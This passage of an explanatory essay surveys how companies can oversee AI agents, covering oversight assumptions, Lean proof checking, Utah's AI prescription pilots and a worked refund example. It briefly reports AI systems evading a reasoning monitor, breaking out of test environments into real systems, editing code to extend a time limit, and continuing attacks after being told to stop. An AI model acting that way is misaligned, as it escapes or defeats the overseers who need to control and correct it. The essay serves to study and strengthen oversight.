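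This is a good reason not to expect a coding agent to attack strangers while it fixes a delivery charge, but a weaker reason to trust it when it meets a refusal, because the matplotlib agent had not been in a hacking exercise. Monitoring also has a gap. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A supervisor should therefore check an agent's actions before reading its reasoning.

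The table gives a verdict on each assumption for agents in use in early December 2026.

| Assumption | Verdict | For which agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits can be stated | Fails for general agents, holds in part for confined ones | Fails where an agent has open-ended tasks and broad access; a company can still state what a confined agent may reach |
| Failures show | Holds in part | Holds where a check does not depend on the agent's own account; fails for much research, analysis and writing |
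| Time suffices | Holds in part | Holds for agents whose work waits for review; fails for those that publish, pay or change live systems unreviewed |
| The supervisor is able and attentive | Holds in part | Holds for short tasks the supervisor understands; fails for expert work they cannot check, and under approval fatigue |
| A safe state exists | Holds in part | Holds for agents working on copies or with good backups; fails for those that can leak data or delete the only copy |
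| Failures do not come all at once | Fails for large fleets, holds in part for small ones | Fails where many agents, or an agent and its checker, run the same model; different models help, but can share faults |
| The system does not work against its supervisor | Holds in part | Has mostly held in routine work with safeguards on; unsafe to assume for capable agents on hard tasks, especially when a person or rule blocks the goal |

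## Choosing an oversight arrangement for more capable agents

When one of the seven assumptions fails, a company can sometimes choose an arrangement that does not depend on it. For example, a supervisor who cannot follow 2,000 actions may still be able to judge one finished result, and an agent that might ignore an order cannot spend money from an account it can't access. But each arrangement has its own conditions, which the company has to check it can meet.

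### Seven arrangements

| Arrangement | What must still be true | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | Failures show at once, there is time to react, and the supervisor stays attentive | Short tasks with slow steps |
| Approval of single actions | The approver understands what each action will do and does not tire | A few actions that nobody can undo |
| Narrow permissions and isolated workspaces | Someone can state what the agent needs, and the barrier holds | Work on copies of files and data |
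| Proposal, review, then execution | The proposal reveals the problem, the reviewer can judge it, and the agent does what it proposed | Costly decisions that can wait |
| Automatic checking of results | Someone can state success exactly, and the checker works | Proofs, and accounts that must balance |
| Other AI systems as monitors | The monitor can detect the failure and does not share the agent's faults | More actions than people can read |
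| Outside bodies that can inspect or halt | They learn of failures early enough to act | Companies with reasons to ignore their own problems |

Watching and approving depend most on human attention, so they are the first to become ineffective. Narrow permissions need much less of the supervisor's attention once the work has begun. AI monitors can keep up with a fast agent, but somebody still has to choose a monitor that makes different mistakes from the agent's, test it with known bad actions and decide the doubtful cases.

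Outside bodies are slow, but they have no stake in finishing the task. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco accident, which protected other people but came too late to help the woman under the car. Manheim and Homewood write that such oversight fails mainly through late detection and irreversible harm, and warn that companies have reasons to hide failures or not look hard for them. Inspectors therefore need access to records as well as the power to stop operations. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market.

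### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

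It took a day to establish that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved.
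4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. The check found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

With this arrangement, people have to understand the short statement but not the proof. It also allows for an uncooperative prover. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner had not seen one try this unasked. He wrote a checker and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof,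 so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Even when Lean has checked a proof, people still need to check that the formal statement is the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and any *n* of 3 or more, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would notice this error, but other statements are much harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, another theorem that an AI system has proved in Lean, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them.

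People can also misunderstand which statement the computer has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its theorems, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs, partly because non-experts find it hard to confirm that code proves what its authors claim.

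Few tasks in a company have a success condition this exact. A computer can check that two sets of accounts agree, but not that the company has treated its customers fairly. Checking a result also does not show why it holds. Mathematicians can trust the Riemann theorem long before they can teach its proof, since Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

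### Prescriptions with less and less review

Nobody can specify in Lean what makes a prescription right for a patient, so medicine has to rely on experience. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) describes three stages of review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them. For later patients, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

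The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This limit makes the later stages easier to justify, because a patient can stop using a cream and a physician can often correct a mistake a few days later.

The patient numbers themselves prove less than they might seem to. If a serious error affects a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

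If the system made one serious error per 1,000 patients, the pilot would have a 90 percent chance of showing none after 100 patients and a 61 percent chance after 500. It would probably move to weekly sampling before anyone had seen the problem. If the physician then checked 50 prescriptions a week, a sample would include such an error about once every 20 weeks. That wait may be acceptable for an error that causes a mild rash, but not for one that could kill a patient.

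Another pilot in Utah's programme ties each stage to results. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI and the physicians to agree in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 before review drops to monthly random samples. But agreement is an imperfect measure, because a physician who sees the AI's answer first may go along with it, and a trivial disagreement counts the same as a dangerous one.

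The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a similar objection to an AI pilot for renewing existing prescriptions. ACP wrote that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use. It added that physicians had rejected, or asked for more information about, some renewals the AI had approved. Those cases were evidence that physician review still affected some renewals.

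Utah started a renewal pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state's AI office a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the state's safeguards the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The offices that replied were parties to the agreement with Doctronic, so the people judging the objection had already committed to the pilot. A company that loosens control in stages could avoid this by letting someone other than the project's sponsor decide when each stage ends.

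### Whether important decisions will wait for people

In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee is optimistic about review and argues that companies can supervise agents much as they supervise staff. When he tried approving Claude Code's actions one at a time, he often did not understand them and began to give it blanket permission for common commands. He therefore prefers to limit what the agent can access. A company has more control over an agent than over an employee because it can make a separate copy of the agent for each task, give that copy only the files it needs and delete it if the result is bad.

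For decisions with larger consequences, Lee would have the agent write a proposal and carry it out only after people review it. Software companies already work this way. They test a change, have an experienced developer read it, release it to perhaps 1 percent of users, and reverse it if something goes wrong.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues doubt that such habits will last. They warn that as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on "expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals that do.

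Lee replies that many organisations could already move faster by dropping reviews. Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers keep them because a serious mistake would do more harm than the delay. Building something also takes time, however quickly an AI designs it. If a factory takes 18 months to build, a month of review adds about 6 percent to that time. During that month, a chief executive may realise she forgot to mention an important goal that no agent, however clever, could have known about.

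The factory example favours Lee's argument. If an agent could write a software change in ten minutes and release it in another ten, a day's review would make the whole job take about 70 times as long, and a competitor that skipped the review would have a large advantage. The pressure that Bengio and colleagues describe should therefore be strongest where execution is as fast as planning, as in software, trading and cyber defence.

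The record so far fits this. Many users of coding agents have switched off permission checks or handed approvals to software. Uber removed the second operator from its test cars so it could run more of them. Airlines, by contrast, still carry two pilots in cruise, because a regulator can stop all of them from dropping to one, and no airline is then at a disadvantage for complying. Lee is probably right about industries where someone can insist on review, or where the person who skips it bears the consequences of the mistake.

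That second condition often fails. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses the term "liability sponge" for a supervisor who absorbs the blame for a system's faults. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. A company that expects its reviewer to take the blame has less reason to pay for a good review. Htin would make employers legally responsible for giving supervisors a workable task and training them on failures. Companies would also have to report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

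A more basic objection, from a reader of Lee's essay, is that an isolated workspace protects a company only while the agent cannot break out of it, and human approval helps only while the agent cannot talk people into agreeing. Lee acknowledges that he does not really believe in superintelligence, so his case is about agents that people can still contain.

The break-ins during Anthropic's tests weaken it even for those agents, because a misconfiguration let them reach real systems. The comparison with staff also has limits. Lee points out that organisations have long coped with dishonest employees, but employees differ from one another and can lose their jobs or go to prison. Copies of a model may all share the same fault, and they have no careers to protect. Lee's methods are still the best starting point for today's agents, provided somebody tests the barriers before relying on them.

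### Whether the reviewers stay capable

Reviews can also continue as a formality after the reviewers have lost the ability to do them well. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and, like Bainbridge, argue that supervisors lose the skills they do not practise. The agent may also learn which problems its supervisors tend to miss.

The experiments with pilots support the idea that people lose skill when they supervise automation, but the evidence about AI is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite an early finding that people who wrote essays with AI had weaker connectivity between brain regions, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. Nobody has yet followed a large group of agent supervisors for several years to measure how much skill they lose.

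Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers:

- The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which makes it harder to drift into agreement.
- At important moments, the software asks the reviewer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- Staff regularly do some of the work without AI.
- Several people share the supervision of a long task in shifts, and the employer drops output targets that reward quick approval.
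- The employer tracks whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- Testers give the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a file they have deleted, to see whether it admits that it cannot do it.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and requires people to authorise each step. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but a tired reviewer may not read them, and a wrong explanation can mislead even an alert reviewer.

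These are good replies, but they do not show that the remedies work, and some of the measures are new and untested on agents. Early evidence also suggests that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so a developer who adds friction could lose customers to one who does not. Shifts, planted errors and independent audits look like the safest choice because they do not depend on people noticing their own fatigue.

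Manheim and Homewood first ask whether anyone can supervise the system at all. They want the company to argue, for each risk, that its method of supervision can detect the failure and deal with it in time. They think real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful, because even the developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Tests or formal proofs can still help.

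They suggest a rough measure of supervision, which multiplies the share of risks it covers by the share of failures it detects and the share it repairs. Suppose a company reviews 90 percent of an agent's payments after sending them, detects 80 percent of the wrong ones and recovers the money from a quarter of those:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18

It repairs only 18 percent of the errors. If it made the same checks before sending the money, it could prevent 72 percent of them, even if the reviewers got no better.

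### A coding agent with access to live payments

The online shop that charged some customers twice for delivery has now fixed the fault. About 2,000 customers are each owed $5, and the shop wants its coding agent to find the orders and send the refunds through the live payment system. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The first job is to decide what the agent may do, according to what the shop could undo.

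| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search a copy of the order records | Nothing to undo, if the copy contains no card numbers | The agent |
| Change code in an isolated workspace | Yes, by discarding the workspace | The agent |
| Put new payment code into service | It can restore the old code, but must correct every order charged in the meantime | A second developer, who tries it on 1 percent of orders first |
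| Send refunds | Rarely, once customers have the money | A finance employee, who approves the whole batch |
| Export card numbers or delete payment records | No, if the data leaks or no copy exists | Nobody, because the agent has no access |

The payment system should enforce the limits itself. It would accept refunds from the agent only to the card used for the order, once per order, and up to $5 each and $10,000 in total. Limits written in the agent's instructions, or in code it can edit, would be much weaker. Passi and Singh describe an AI research system whose experiments ran past a time limit. The system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

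**Time budget.** If the payment system can send ten refunds a second, all 2,000 will be gone in less than three and a half minutes, before anyone has opened the list. The shop should therefore hold the batch until the next working day, which costs the customers very little. After approval, it could release 100 refunds an hour, or $500. The most it can lose before a stop takes effect is:

*r* × (*d* + *s*)

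Here *r* is the amount released per hour, *d* is the number of hours until someone notices the error, and *s* is the number of hours needed to stop. If an angry email arrives after two hours and stopping takes 15 minutes, the shop loses at most $1,125 instead of $10,000.

The finance employee does not need to read code but must know how the shop records orders and payments. Before opening the agent's list, they should use the accounts to estimate how many customers paid twice. If they expect about 2,000 and the agent lists 3,100, the shop should not send any refunds until somebody has explained the difference. Software can compare all the refunds with the order records, so the employee only has to check a random sample and the unusual cases, such as customers who have already complained and been refunded.

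Learned Hand's legal test for negligence helps to decide how much of this checking is worth doing. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Reading one refund might cost $1 of staff time. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, the expected loss on each is half a cent, so reading all 2,000 isn't worthwhile. But if there is a 1 in 50 chance that the whole batch is wrong, the expected loss is $200, and an hour's review for $30 is worthwhile even if it catches only half of such errors.

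The stop control belongs in the payment system, where it can cancel the agent's access and freeze its refunds without the agent's cooperation. Customers' ordinary payments should continue, just as pilots keep the yaw damper on when they disconnect an autopilot. Each refund needs a unique reference so that a restart cannot send it twice. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the refunds, but restarting them should require both a developer and the finance employee. The agent also needs a way to abandon a task and report what it could not finish.

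Some developers want their models to cooperate, as a matter of principle, when people stop them. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026, as THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If an agent following the code reached the shop's $10,000 limit with refunds still to send, it would stop and report the remaining refunds rather than look for another account to pay from.

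This addresses the seventh assumption, but Microsoft was not yet using the draft for training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A written rule also does not show how a model will behave, since one of the models in the British tests sometimes kept attacking after being plainly told to stop. The shop can get better evidence by blocking a refund in a copy of the payment system and observing what the agent does, but it should keep its own stop control whatever the result.

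When deciding whether to loosen or tighten oversight, the shop can judge the agent's reliability more accurately by counting batches than by counting individual refunds. One piece of code produced all 2,000 correct refunds, and a mistake in it could have made them all wrong, so they are closer to a single test than to 2,000 successes. The shop would need about 60 batches without an error to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 goes wrong, which would take more than a year at one batch a week.

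An organization can loosen control sooner where the possible loss is small. After reviewers find no errors in 20 batches, it might let the agent send batches worth up to $200 without prior approval and review them the next day. A clean record counts only if the reviewers would have noticed an error, so they should also have caught at least nine out of ten errors planted to test them.

Tightening supervision should need much less evidence than loosening it. If the agent tries to get around a limit or gives a false account of its work, one case is enough for the shop to go back to approving every batch. A new version of the model or a new kind of task is also enough, because the old record then comes from a different system or job. If nobody at the shop understands the payment records well enough to review them, the shop should let the agent prepare the list of refunds and have its staff send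 the money.
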